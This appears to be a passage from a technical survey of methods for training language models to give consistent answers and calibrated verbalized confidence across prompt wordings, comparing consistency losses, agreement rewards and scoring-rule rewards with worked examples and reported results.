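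The proof splits $\log (q_i/p_j)$ into $\log (q_i/\bar q) + \log (\bar q/p_j)$ and averages over the teachers. Only the first term on the right-hand side of the identity depends on the student, so learning from every teacher at once is the same as learning from their average. The result also applies to swarm distillation because the swarm distillation loss differs from the identity's left-hand side only by an amount that is constant under the stopped gradient.

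For example, three wordings of a yes/no question might give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, which average 0.6. The table shows the penalty for a student at different values.

| Student's probability of "Yes" | Divergence from the average | Constant term | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
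| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 1.04 |

The penalty is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 under all three wordings. Its answer to the wording that disagreed switches to "Yes", and it becomes less confident on the other two. This is useful for confidence, because disagreement between wordings becomes uncertainty about the answer.

The average has weaknesses as a target, however. One extreme wording can pull it below 0.5 even when most wordings are above. If the probabilities of "Yes" were 0.6, 0.6 and 0.03, the average would be 0.41, and training would push the first two wordings toward "No" even if "Yes" was correct. The target also moves, because the teachers change along with the model. If training could adjust each wording separately, the sum of their log-odds would stay constant, and the three wordings in the table would meet at 0.61. But in a real model the wordings share weights,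 and the penalty doesn't favour 0.61 over any other value on which they agree.

Later results for swarm distillation are mixed. Cao and colleagues found in 2024 that it made answers more consistent but lowered performance, according to Hejabi and colleagues. When Hejabi and colleagues tested it themselves, on Qwen2.5-3B and the same 11 datasets, agreement between answers fell by 0.4 percentage points on average. F1 rose by 1.4 points. F1 is a performance score out of 100 that balances how often the model is right when it chooses a label against how many of that label's cases it finds. The gains that Zhou and colleagues found with T0 evidently do not extend to every model.

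### Letting the majority decide

Hejabi and colleagues instead propose Flip-Flop Consistency, which replaces the average with a vote and needs no correct answers during training. It works as follows for each example.

1. The model scores every possible label under every template, and the label with the highest score counts as that template's vote. If more than half of the templates vote for one label, that label becomes the *pseudo-label*, a stand-in for the correct answer. If no label has a majority, the training program skips the example.
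2. A cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the pseudo-label's probability, raises that probability under every template, including those that voted for something else.
3. Each template that voted with the majority gets a margin, which is the log-likelihood of the pseudo-label minus that of its closest rival. The templates with the largest margins form a confident group. The dissenters and the lukewarm supporters form another group. If the vote is unanimous and the typical margin is large enough, all the templates count as confident.
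4. A KL penalty moves each template outside the confident group toward that group's average distribution, with more weight when the gap between the groups is larger. A Jensen–Shannon penalty keeps the confident templates close to one another.

In the earlier example, "Yes" wins the vote two to one. The wordings at 0.9 and 0.8 form the confident group, so the KL penalty moves the third toward 0.85 instead of 0.6. But the cross-entropy loss is lowest only when the pseudo-label has a probability of 1. The alignment penalties don't counteract this, because they are zero whenever the wordings agree, whatever the probability. The combined loss is therefore lowest when all three wordings give "Yes" a probability of 1, which removes the uncertainty that swarm distillation would have preserved.

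The method increased agreement, which Hejabi and colleagues measured as the chance that two randomly chosen templates lead to the same answer. Averaged over the 11 datasets, agreement rose from 66.9% to 78.5% for Qwen2.5-3B, and F1 rose from 47.5 to 56.5. For Llama-3.2-3B, agreement rose by 14.2 points and F1 by 8.0. The hidden states just before the answer also became more alike across templates on 10 of the 11 datasets, so the training changed the model's internal processing as well as its final choice of label.

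Nearly all of the increase in agreement came from the vote. Training with only the cross-entropy loss, without the confident group or the alignment penalties, raised agreement on Qwen2.5-3B by 11.68 points, compared with 11.62 for the full method. The full method raised F1 slightly more, by 8.94 points compared with 8.36. Adding the alignment penalties reduced agreement by about 3 points or more on two of the three ANLI datasets, which are harder versions of the task in RTE, but raised it by 4.6 points on HellaSwag.

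The improvement also carried over to tasks outside the training data. Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on one dataset at a time and tested it on each of the others, 80 combinations in all. Agreement increased in 64 combinations and F1 in 74. Across all 80, agreement rose by an average of 7.5 points. They did not train on the three datasets where the method had worked worst, so this average covers only transfer from datasets where it had worked better.

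They tested unfamiliar templates by training on 5 or 10 of the 15 templates for each ANLI dataset and testing on the last five. For RTE, they trained on five and tested on the other five. Agreement on the unseen templates was higher than in the untrained model and generally increased with the number of training templates. On one ANLI dataset, results got slightly worse when going from 5 to 10 templates. They recovered with all 15, but that training set included the test templates. All the templates came from the same public collection, so the experiment provides little evidence about typing errors or how users rephrase their own questions.

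The method also relies on some labelled data. Hejabi and colleagues chose its settings separately for each dataset and used F1 on labelled validation examples to decide which version of the trained model to keep. Someone with no labels would have to make those choices without checking them against correct answers.

All of these results concern answers. The paper lists calibration as something it did not evaluate, so it gives no evidence on whether the probabilities behind the more consistent answers became more or less trustworthy.

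### When the majority is wrong

The cross-entropy loss can make those probabilities less reliable because it raises confidence in the majority answer whether or not it is correct. Suppose the majority answer is right on 60% of the questions where the wordings split two to one. If training raises confidence in that answer to 1, the Brier score on those questions is 0.40. It would be 0.24 at the 0.6 confidence that averaging gave in the example.

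Hejabi and colleagues checked how good the majority labels were before training. A majority existed for 93.9% of the validation examples, and the labels had an average F1 of 59.5, but F1 varied widely between datasets. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the templates produced a majority for 99.6% of examples, but the majority labels had an F1 of 1.2. A model can score this low by giving the same answer to nearly every question, so the score doesn't mean that 99% of the labels were wrong. It shows that near-perfect agreement can be almost useless as evidence that the labels are correct.

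Training on WiC then raised Qwen's agreement from 85.0% to 87.0% and lowered its F1 from 11.5 to 10.0. On WSC, agreement rose by about a point and F1 fell by 0.7. These changes are small, but they are what we would expect if training strengthens a shared mistake.

Hejabi and colleagues argue, from earlier research, that an answer on which several wordings agree is more likely to be correct than one that appears under a single wording, because wrong answers tend to vary. The method also ignores examples without a majority answer, which removes the most doubtful cases, though the researchers acknowledge that this biases training toward easier examples. The trained model can also become better than its labels. On HellaSwag, the majority labels had an F1 of 37.8, but the trained model reached 70.3 on the test questions. These scores come from different sets of questions, but the test questions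 are unlikely to have simply been easier, because the untrained model had an F1 of only 35.4 on them. Perhaps the wrong labels varied enough for the model to learn the pattern in the correct ones.

These replies are persuasive about accuracy but leave the question of confidence open. Certainty does little harm when a model is almost always right, and on StoryCloze, another test of choosing an ending, the trained Qwen model had an F1 of 96.3. On CB, a small dataset similar to RTE, its F1 was 31.8 after training, and the same push toward certainty would be harmful. Using the share of votes as the target instead of a single winning label would push the model less toward certainty, since a two-to-one split would give a target probability of 0.67. Hejabi and colleagues did not test this.

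Another remedy is to train for agreement and correctness together, which requires knowing the correct answers. Qiang and colleagues proposed one such method, *prompt perturbation consistency learning*, in 2024. As Hejabi and colleagues describe it, the model receives a clean request and a version altered with synonyms, a paraphrase or similar-sounding phrases. A cross-entropy loss trains it to give the correct output for both, and a Jensen–Shannon penalty reduces the difference between its output distributions. The method recovered much of the performance lost to the alterations. If both outputs are wrong in the same way, the Jensen–Shannon penalty is zero but the cross-entropy losses are not, so the model cannot minimize the total loss by giving the same wrong output twice.

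Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, put the correct answer into the training data less directly. A capable model such as GPT-4 paraphrases a question, answers each paraphrase and shortens the answers to a word or two. It then picks the best answer to each paraphrase from a list that includes the known correct one. Smaller models fine-tuned on the resulting pairs gave answers that were more than twice as consistent as before. This result also concerns answers rather than confidence, and the training examples, which pair each paraphrase with one short answer, don't include how sure the model should be.

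### Rewarding agreement in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each answer, so it can reward agreement between answers of any length. The usual algorithm is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and each one receives a reward. To get an answer's *advantage*, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from that answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

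*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) applies this to systems that look up documents before answering. It generates six paraphrases of each question and samples four answers to each paraphrase. An answer's reward is its average similarity to answers to the other paraphrases, measured by how many words or short phrases they share. To save computation, the training program compares each answer with only three of the others.

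Llama-3.1-8B was trained without reference answers on open-ended questions from ELI5, a set of requests for simple explanations. The share of answer pairs that a larger model judged to convey the same information rose from 62.8% to 72.7%, and judged accuracy rose from 74% to 78%. On Natural Questions, a second open-ended set, agreement rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, but accuracy fell from 61% to 59%.

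For questions with short factual answers, the training could also reward correctness. The table gives the paper's results for Qwen2.5-3B on TriviaQA.

| Reward | Exactly correct answers (%) | Pairs with the same information (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 51.5 | 79.0 |
| Correctness only | 54.0 | 75.0 |
| Both | 60.0 | 81.8 |

Each reward improved the quantity it measured more than the other reward did, and combining them improved both quantities the most. This is the strongest evidence that an agreement reward can add something to a correctness reward, although it again concerns answers rather than confidence.

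A similar reward can be much less useful if it measures the wrong thing. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of questions that differed only in whether the asker was male or female. The reward was higher when the two answers had similar entropy, a measure of how varied the symbols in a text are. But two answers can have the same entropy and recommend opposite things. The average difference in entropy was also not statistically significant before training (p = 0.07 for questions about jobs and 0.16 for investments), so there was little for the method to correct.

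An agreement reward can have no effect, as Jiang and Zhai (2026) found in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen3.5-9B lists of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked a yes/no question about the order of two people. An equivalent wording might say "Bob is behind Amy" and list the statements in a different order. They trained the model on four wordings of each problem, sampling four answers per wording. A correct answer earned one point, plus half the amount by which its agreement with the answers to the other wordings exceeded chance.

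To see why the bonus did nothing, suppose the correct answer is "yes" and the model answers one wording with three yeses and one no. Nine of its twelve answers to the other three wordings are "yes". The overall share of yeses is 12/16 = 0.75, so two random answers would match with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Each "yes" matches 9/12 = 0.75 of the answers to the other wordings, which exceeds chance by 0.125 and earns a bonus of 0.0625, while the "no" earns nothing.

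| | Reward for "yes" | Reward for "no" | Group average | Standard deviation | Advantage of "yes" | Advantage of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the bonus | 1 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.433 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| With the bonus | 1.0625 | 0 | 0.797 | 0.460 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

The advantages are identical with and without the bonus. All four samples for a wording are compared with the same set of answers from the other wordings, so every "yes" gets one reward and every "no" gets another. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between the two rewards, so the advantages depend only on which reward is higher and how many samples have each. The bonus could change them only by ranking a wrong answer above a correct one, and it is too small to do that. On every step that changed the model, the advantages in the training logs pointed in the same direction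 as they would have without the bonus.

Not every agreement reward has this flaw. The work on document-lookup systems also computed advantages separately for each paraphrase, but its reward still had an effect, probably because its answers were free text. Four different answers to one paraphrase can have four different similarity scores, and dividing by the standard deviation preserves their relative spacing. On open-ended questions, the agreement reward also had no correctness reward to compete with.

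Jiang and Zhai then changed the algorithm so that the bonus could affect training, by putting all sixteen answers to a problem into one group and no longer dividing by the standard deviation. With the bonus, the model gave the same answer to both versions of a problem 1.8 percentage points more often in one training run and 0.2 points more often in another. Changing only the random seed could shift the result by 1.3 to 2.8 points, so this is not a clear improvement. The bonus added little because the majority answer was nearly always correct on the problems where the sampled answers differed, so rewarding agreement pushed the model in almost the same direction as rewarding correctness.

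Answers still became far more consistent. In the original experiment, where the bonus had no effect, the share of problems with the same answer in both versions rose from 60.0% to 83.5% in one run and 81.3% in the other, averaged over twelve kinds of relation whose vocabulary was not used in training. The reward for correctness must have produced the whole increase. Only about 30 of the 600 training steps contributed, because in the rest the four answers to each wording were all alike and every advantage was zero.

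A consistency loss did much worse in the same study. Supervised fine-tuning on pairs of wordings brought the model to 100% accuracy on the relations it trained on. On the "in front of" and "behind" problems, which it had not seen, agreement was 57.3% before training, 58.0% after training without a Jensen–Shannon penalty, and 58.3% after training with it. A penalty on disagreement can therefore be nearly useless outside the cases the model was trained on. The reinforcement-learning runs used different data and a different amount of training, so the comparison does not show that reinforcement learning is generally better.

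Jiang and Zhai didn't measure confidence directly, but their figures give a rough estimate of it. They sent each original prompt to the model a second time and recorded how often the answer was the same, which estimates the model's average sample-agreement confidence. On the "in front of" and "behind" problems, this rate rose from 64.8% to 93.7% in the better run, while accuracy on the same prompts rose from 55.6% to 81.2%. Average confidence thus exceeded accuracy by about 9 points before training and 12.5 points after. Agreement between the two versions of a problem rose less, from 57.3% to 73.3%. After training, the model often answered each wording with near-certainty but still gave different answers to different wordings.

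### The missing penalty on stated confidence

All of these methods act on answers or on the probabilities of answer tokens. Literature searches found no method that penalises the spread of verbalized confidence across wordings, although one may exist. Such a method would be useful, at least for smaller models. Xia and colleagues compared the confidence that models stated under different elicitation prompts, some using a scale from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 10, and found that the scores matched less well in smaller models than in larger ones.

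Such a penalty would be easy to write as a reward. A training program could sample several confidence statements for each wording and penalize each one by its squared distance from the average under the other wordings. Computing advantages separately for each wording would not cancel this reward, because confidence can take many values. If the other wordings averaged 70%, statements of 60%, 75% and 95% would receive different scores. But a model that always wrote 95% would receive no penalty, so the reward would also need a term for correctness.

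The closest existing method is in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025). It samples several answers to the same question and fine-tunes the model to state a confidence based on how many agree. If seven of ten samples agree, for example, the target is 70%. For trivia questions, GPT-4.1 first groups answers that mean the same thing.

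This trains verbalized confidence without needing correct answers, but it does not make confidence consistent across wordings. If nine of ten samples agree when the question is phrased another way, the target for that phrasing is 90%, and training teaches the model to reproduce the difference between phrasings. Pooling the samples from both phrasings would fix this. If the same answer were the most common under both, sixteen of the twenty samples would agree, and both phrasings would have a target of 80%.

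## Training for correct confidence on many wordings

An answer key, like pooled samples, can give two phrasings of a question the same training target. If a model's confidence that Astana is Kazakhstan's capital were right under every wording, it would also be the same under every wording. On this view, unstable confidence is one form of wrong confidence. The remedy is to vary the prompts in training and reward confidence that matches correctness, without a separate penalty for differences in confidence between wordings.

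### The penalty on disagreement inside a scoring rule

For a single prompt, the expected Brier penalty on a confidence of $p$ is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the answer's true chance of being correct. Suppose a model has confidences $p_1, \dots, p_K$ in the same answer under $K$ wordings, with an average of $\bar p$. Writing each $p_k - q$ as $(p_k - \bar p) + (\bar p - q)$ and averaging over the wordings gives

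$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-q)^2 + q(1-q) = (\bar p - q)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2 + q(1-q),$$

because the cross terms cancel. The first term on the right is the error of the average confidence. The second is the variance across wordings, which is the square of the standard deviation that measures confidence consistency. Training cannot change the third. The penalty is lowest only when the confidence is $q$ under every wording.

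In the Kazakhstan example, confidence in Astana was 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, an average of 0.625. Astana is correct, so the average Brier penalty is 0.238. Of this, 0.141 comes from the average confidence being too low and 0.097 from the variance across wordings, so about 40% of the penalty is already for inconsistency. A consistency loss has only the variance term, so it gives no penalty to a model that always writes 95%, whereas the Brier score penalises that model on every answer whose true chance of being correct is different.

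The argument also holds when a change in wording changes the answer. If reordering the options leads the model to answer "Almaty" instead of "Astana", the target for that prompt is the probability that Almaty is correct, regardless of the model's confidence in Astana. A penalty on differences in confidence between the model's answers to each wording would push its confidence in Almaty toward its confidence in Astana.

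A model can be calibrated under every wording of a question and still change its confidence from one wording to another. An answer to a factual question is either right or wrong, so a "true chance" of 70% means that 70% of the answers that look alike to the model are right. Which answers look alike can depend on the wording. Suppose a model gives twenty answers, half of them correct. Under a clumsy wording, it assigns all of them a confidence of 0.5. Under a clear wording, it assigns 0.9 to ten answers, of which nine are right, and 0.1 to the other ten, of which one is right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated under both wordings, yet it differs by 0.4 on every answer. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 for the clumsy wording and 0.09 for the clear one, so training on both with this score rewards the model for drawing the same distinctions each time. It can do so only if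 it can extract the same information from both wordings.

The other gap in the argument is that five wordings of one training question all have the same label. A model trained on them for long enough can memorise 100% confidence in its answer to that question, which is stable across wordings but doesn't help with new questions. The argument holds for new questions only to the extent that the model generalises.

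### Three ways to train the stated number

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the Brier score to verbalized confidence without reinforcement learning. The model answers a question and writes "Confidence:". The training program checks the answer and reads the probability of each number from 0 to 100 as the next token. The loss is

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2,$$

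where $w_i$ is the probability of writing the number $i$, and $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives "90" a probability of 0.9 and "50" a probability of 0.1, and its answer is wrong, the loss is 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.754.

The expected loss is a weighted average of the penalties for the individual numbers, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the number closest to $q$, which has the smallest penalty. The loss therefore also discourages random variation between runs. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, writing 60% half the time and 80% the other half gives an average loss of 0.22, compared with 0.21 for always writing 70%.

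ConfTuner's loss covers all 101 confidence values, from 0% to 100%, at every step, whereas reinforcement learning can reward only the values the model writes. The gradient on each value is still proportional to its current probability, so a model that almost never writes 60% will move toward it slowly.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the answer and the confidence together. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning models gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a Brier penalty:

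$$R = y - (c - y)^2,$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence. A correct answer at 0.9 earns 0.99 and a wrong one at 0.9 earns −0.81. At a confidence of 0.3 the rewards are 0.51 and −0.09.

One might worry that the model could earn more by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. With the Brier penalty alone that would be a perfect strategy. But if a model states its true chance $q$, its expected reward under RLCR is

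$$q - q(1-q) = q^2,$$

which rises with $q$, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be correct and report its chance honestly. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule works in this way if the correctness reward is large enough.

The logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is unbounded and does not have this property. If it replaced the Brier term, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being correct would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. On hard questions, where the chance of being correct is below about 65%, the reward would therefore favour deliberately wrong answers.

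*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score but fixes the answer first, so the model cannot gain by changing it. The model answers, then writes a confidence from 0 to 10 in a separate step. Only the second step earns a reward, which is $\log c$ if the answer was correct and $\log(1-c)$ if it was wrong, where $c$ is the confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This score penalizes confident wrong answers much more than the Brier score does. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.69 at a confidence of 0.5 and 2.3 at 0.9. At 1.0 it would be infinite, but the researchers cap it by treating probabilities below 0.001 as 0.001.

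The table compares each trained model with the untrained one on new questions of the kind used in training. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one source. Damani and colleagues supplied passages with their questions, which is one reason accuracy figures can't be compared across rows.

| Method and model | Questions | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfTuner, Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 36.2% → 33.2% |
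| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.54 → 0.69 | 39.7% → 62.1% |
| Rewarding Doubt, Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.59 → 0.86 | 63.1% → 63.1% |

All three methods reduced ECE by more than 90%. AUROC also rose, so the models did not lower ECE by giving every answer the same middling confidence. RLCR's large accuracy gain comes from the correctness reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 63.0% accuracy, but its ECE was 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

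The gains are less impressive elsewhere. With ConfTuner, Qwen2.5-7B still had an ECE of 0.421 on HotpotQA, down from 0.631. On six question sets unlike its training data, RLCR had an average ECE of 0.21, about half the untrained model's 0.40 but seven times RLCR's own ECE on HotpotQA. The training data and procedure determine how close a model gets to the confidence that the scoring rule rewards most.

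### Other prompts, other scales and repeated runs

Li and colleagues ran the broadest tests of whether trained confidence depends on the prompt used to elicit it. They asked trained models to state their confidence as "high", "medium" or "low" instead of as a percentage. Averaged over five question sets, the trained Llama model's AUROC was 0.65 with these words and 0.67 with percentages, compared with 0.57 for the untrained model. Most of the gain in discrimination therefore carried over to the new scale.

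They also asked Llama to express its uncertainty in its own words and had GPT-4o convert phrases such as "I'm fairly certain" into percentages. The trained model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.164, four times as high as with stated percentages but lower than the untrained model's 0.281. Some of the increase may come from how GPT-4o converted the phrases. When the prompt asked for the confidence before the answer, average ECE over the five sets was 0.177, compared with 0.108 in the usual order and 0.340 for the untrained model. Some loss is reasonable in that case because the model has less information before it writes its answer.

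RLCR prompts the model to reason, answer, write an analysis of what might be wrong and then state its confidence. Damani and colleagues tested the trained model with an instruction to skip the analysis. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the other datasets. Writing the analysis evidently helps, but the model kept most of its calibration improvement without it.

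The transfer experiments in Rewarding Doubt were a similar test, because the multiple-choice questions used a different prompt from the trivia questions in training. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, training lowered ECE from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, ECE did not improve (0.282 before and 0.293 after), although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. A third prompt asked the model to list every correct answer to a question and give a confidence for each. ECE on this task fell from 0.532 to 0.178, compared with 0.106 for a model trained on it.

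So some of what a model learns from training with one prompt carries over to other prompts. But these results are averages over many questions, and the researchers did not report, for any of the comparisons, how much confidence in one fixed answer changed between prompts.

Damani and colleagues measured how much confidence varies across repeated runs of a single prompt. They fixed an answer, had the model write several analyses of it and recorded the confidence after each. The standard deviation was small for most answers. Averaging the confidences improved the Brier score slightly, as one would expect if there was little noise to average out.

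Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-Level Reward*, report much less stability in a model they trained with RLCR. They sampled eight complete responses to each of 1,000 HotpotQA questions and grouped the answers by meaning. Stated confidence still varied widely within a group. For one question, three responses gave the same correct song title with three different confidences.

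Damani and colleagues kept the answer and its reasoning fixed and resampled only the analysis. Yu and colleagues resampled everything, so two responses could reach the same answer by different arguments. Some variation in confidence is therefore legitimate in their test, because a sound derivation deserves more confidence than a shaky one, but for a user who sees only the answer, the stated confidence still depends on chance.

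The training also differed. Yu and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on 10,000 questions with eight responses each, whereas the original work updated the full model on 20,000 questions with 32 responses each. Yu and colleagues' RLCR models had an ECE of 0.20 to 0.23 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.03 in the original work. The instability may therefore reflect a weaker replication of the method, or the original result may depend on compute-intensive training.

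A learned format also failed in a different way when Yu and colleagues tried Rewarding Doubt. A Mistral model trained with this method began to write decimals such as 0.85 instead of whole numbers from 0 to 10, so the original software could not read any of its confidence scores on four question sets. They had to add a rule for decimals before they could score the model.

### Rewarding agreement only when the answer is right

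Yu and colleagues' method, *Calibration with Semantic Reward* (CSR), trains agreement among a model's sampled answers rather than a stated confidence number, which they conclude is the wrong thing to train. The model therefore never has to state its confidence. It writes eight answers to each question, and a second model judges which are correct and which mean the same thing. Each answer receives one reward for being correct. A second reward penalises a correct answer for every sample that disagrees with it, and a wrong answer for every sample that agrees with it.

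CSR addresses the main objection to agreement rewards, which is that they reinforce shared mistakes. It favors wrong answers that differ from each other over wrong answers that agree. However, training with CSR requires an answer key.

When the researchers trained with only the second reward, the agreement reward, accuracy collapsed. Suppose that the eight answers to the Kazakhstan question are "Astana" three times, "Almaty" twice and three other cities once each. Each "Astana" is correct but is penalized for the five samples that disagree with it. Each "Almaty" is penalized for the one other sample that agrees with it, and a city that appears once is not penalized. On this reward alone, the best response to a hard question is therefore a wrong answer that no other sample gives. Adding the correctness reward prevents this. The researchers also increase the weight of the agreement reward gradually,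 so that the model can first learn to get some answers right.

At test time the model again answers eight times. Its confidence is $e^{-H}$, where the entropy $H$ measures how spread out the answers are across groups of equivalent answers. Eight matching answers give a confidence of 1, and a split of five to three gives 0.52.

| Model | Average ECE, untrained | Average ECE, CSR | Average AUROC, untrained | Average AUROC, CSR |
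|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.056 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.085 | 0.047 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The averages cover HotpotQA, which supplied the training questions, and three datasets not used in training. CSR slightly reduced accuracy. On HotpotQA, the Llama model was right 27.5% of the time, compared with 30.3% after training with the correctness reward alone. CSR also had lower average ECE than RLCR and Rewarding Doubt in every model, but that comparison is less fair because CSR's confidence comes from agreement among samples, while theirs is a number from a single response. The paper's versions of both methods were also weaker than the originals.

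All eight samples come from the same prompt, so the reward does not measure whether answers agree across wordings. Drawing the samples from several paraphrases would be simple. A correct answer would then lose reward whenever another wording produced a different answer, and a wrong answer would gain no reward for being consistent across wordings. Yu and colleagues' experiments do not include this version.

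### How far trained confidence transfers

If a model has one underlying estimate of whether it is right, training it to report that estimate well in one format should improve its reports in other formats. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* tested this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, using supervised targets based on agreement among sampled answers instead of a scoring-rule reward.

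In its main experiments, the confidence target for an answer was the measured accuracy of answers with the same level of agreement among samples. If answers on which seven of ten samples agreed were right only half the time, the target would be 50% rather than 70%. On new questions from the training sets, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE was 0.04 to 0.08 with these targets, compared with 0.23 to 0.40 when the targets were the raw shares of agreeing samples. AUROC, which depends only on how the confidence scores rank answers, was about the same either way.

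Some of the benefit carried over to new subjects. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's results after training on academic questions, school mathematics and trivia. The last column shows results for a model that also learned to compare its confidence in two questions.

| Test set | ECE, untrained | ECE, trained on ratings | ECE, trained on ratings and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
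| LegalBench (law) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Calibration got worse on TruthfulQA, where it had already been good, but AUROC rose on all three sets, by 0.04 to 0.06 after training on ratings alone.

Training on either confidence ratings or comparisons did not improve the other. In the comparison task, the model sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. A model that would give 0.8 to its answer to the first question and 0.5 to its answer to the second should pick the first, so good ratings imply good comparisons. But on the legal questions, for example, the chance of picking the question with higher sample agreement fell from 0.55 to 0.50 after training on ratings.

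This result counts against the view that stability follows from correct confidence, because the two formats measure the same thing, yet answers improved in only one of them. It is good evidence that a format absent from training may not benefit. It doesn't rule out transfer across ordinary rewording, since a comparison differs more from a rating than two phrasings of a rating request differ from each other. ConfTuner's results with word scales suggest that some such transfer happens.

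Training on both formats helped GPT-4.1-mini with both. Llama's ratings improved too, but it did worse on comparisons than after training on comparisons alone. Its chance of picking the question with higher agreement was 0.66, down from 0.69. Adding formats to the training data is therefore a sensible remedy, but it can make a model worse at one of them.

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for a different kind of calibration. The researchers trained 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters to produce random numbers from a stated distribution. A model is calibrated in this sense if its outputs occur with the requested frequencies, so a simulated die should show six on a sixth of its rolls. No answer is right or wrong, and the model doesn't have to judge its own knowledge.

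All the training prompts used one template, which asked for exactly one random number from a named distribution with given parameters. For most models, training narrowed the gap between the numbers produced and the requested distribution, typically by a factor of two to four, including for kinds of distribution absent from training. When the researchers reworded the request in four ways, the trained models did better on their worst rewording than the untrained model did on its best.

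Fine-tuning on a single template can teach a skill that still works when the prompt is reworded. This finding is only indirectly relevant to confidence, because the prompt states the target distribution, whereas a question doesn't state the chance that an answer is correct. The trained models also beat the untrained model under every rewording, but they may not have performed equally well under all of them.

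### Varied wordings with and without a consistency term

None of the confidence methods described so far included varied wording in training. The tests that did include it measured answers rather than confidence. RoParQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with paraphrases, came with a fine-tuning method that trains a model to reason its way to the same correct answer across paraphrases. After this training, accuracy varied less between versions of a question, and small models became about as consistent as much larger models without it. Flip-Flop Consistency usually worked better on unseen templates when it trained on more templates.

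A more direct comparison of the two approaches used robot policies, which are models that turn instructions into movements. Adding an explicit consistency term to training on paraphrased instructions produced no detectable gain. This result also concerns behaviour, not confidence, and it doesn't rule out a gain.

The scoring-rule calculation plausibly explains this. When every wording has the same correct target, the ordinary loss already penalises differences in confidence between wordings. A consistency term gives that penalty more weight but doesn't change the optimum. If the model isn't flexible enough to reach that optimum, the term trades some correctness for agreement, which could be worthwhile if stable confidence is valuable in itself.

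Other evidence suggests that an agreement term can help in practice. The document-lookup system got more trivia questions right when trained with both agreement and correctness rewards than with the correctness reward alone. This may be because correctness is scored only as right or wrong, while similarity to other answers is graded, so the combined reward gives the model more information at each step. The Brier score for verbalized confidence is already graded, so there is less reason to expect the same benefit there.

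### One elicitation prompt at a time

The scoring-rule argument requires many wordings in training, and the methods that supply its best results mostly use one.

| Method | Elicitation prompts in training | Changes at test time |
|---|---|---|
| ConfTuner | one for each numerical scale | word scale, free text, confidence before the answer |
| RLCR | one for each training set | no written analysis of uncertainty |
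| Rewarding Doubt | one for each type of question | multiple-choice and multiple-answer prompts |
| CSR | none, because the model only answers | new question sets |

A training set normally contains each question in only one wording. The variance term in the calculation is then absent from the training loss, because there is no spread to penalise. Any stability across wordings has to come from generalisation.

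While designing their prompts, Bani-Harouni and colleagues found that giving the model a role such as "expert" changed its verbalized confidence, so they kept the prompt neutral. That is sensible for a controlled experiment, but a company that deploys the model may well open its prompt with such a role. The researchers could instead have trained the model with many roles and applied the same reward to each.

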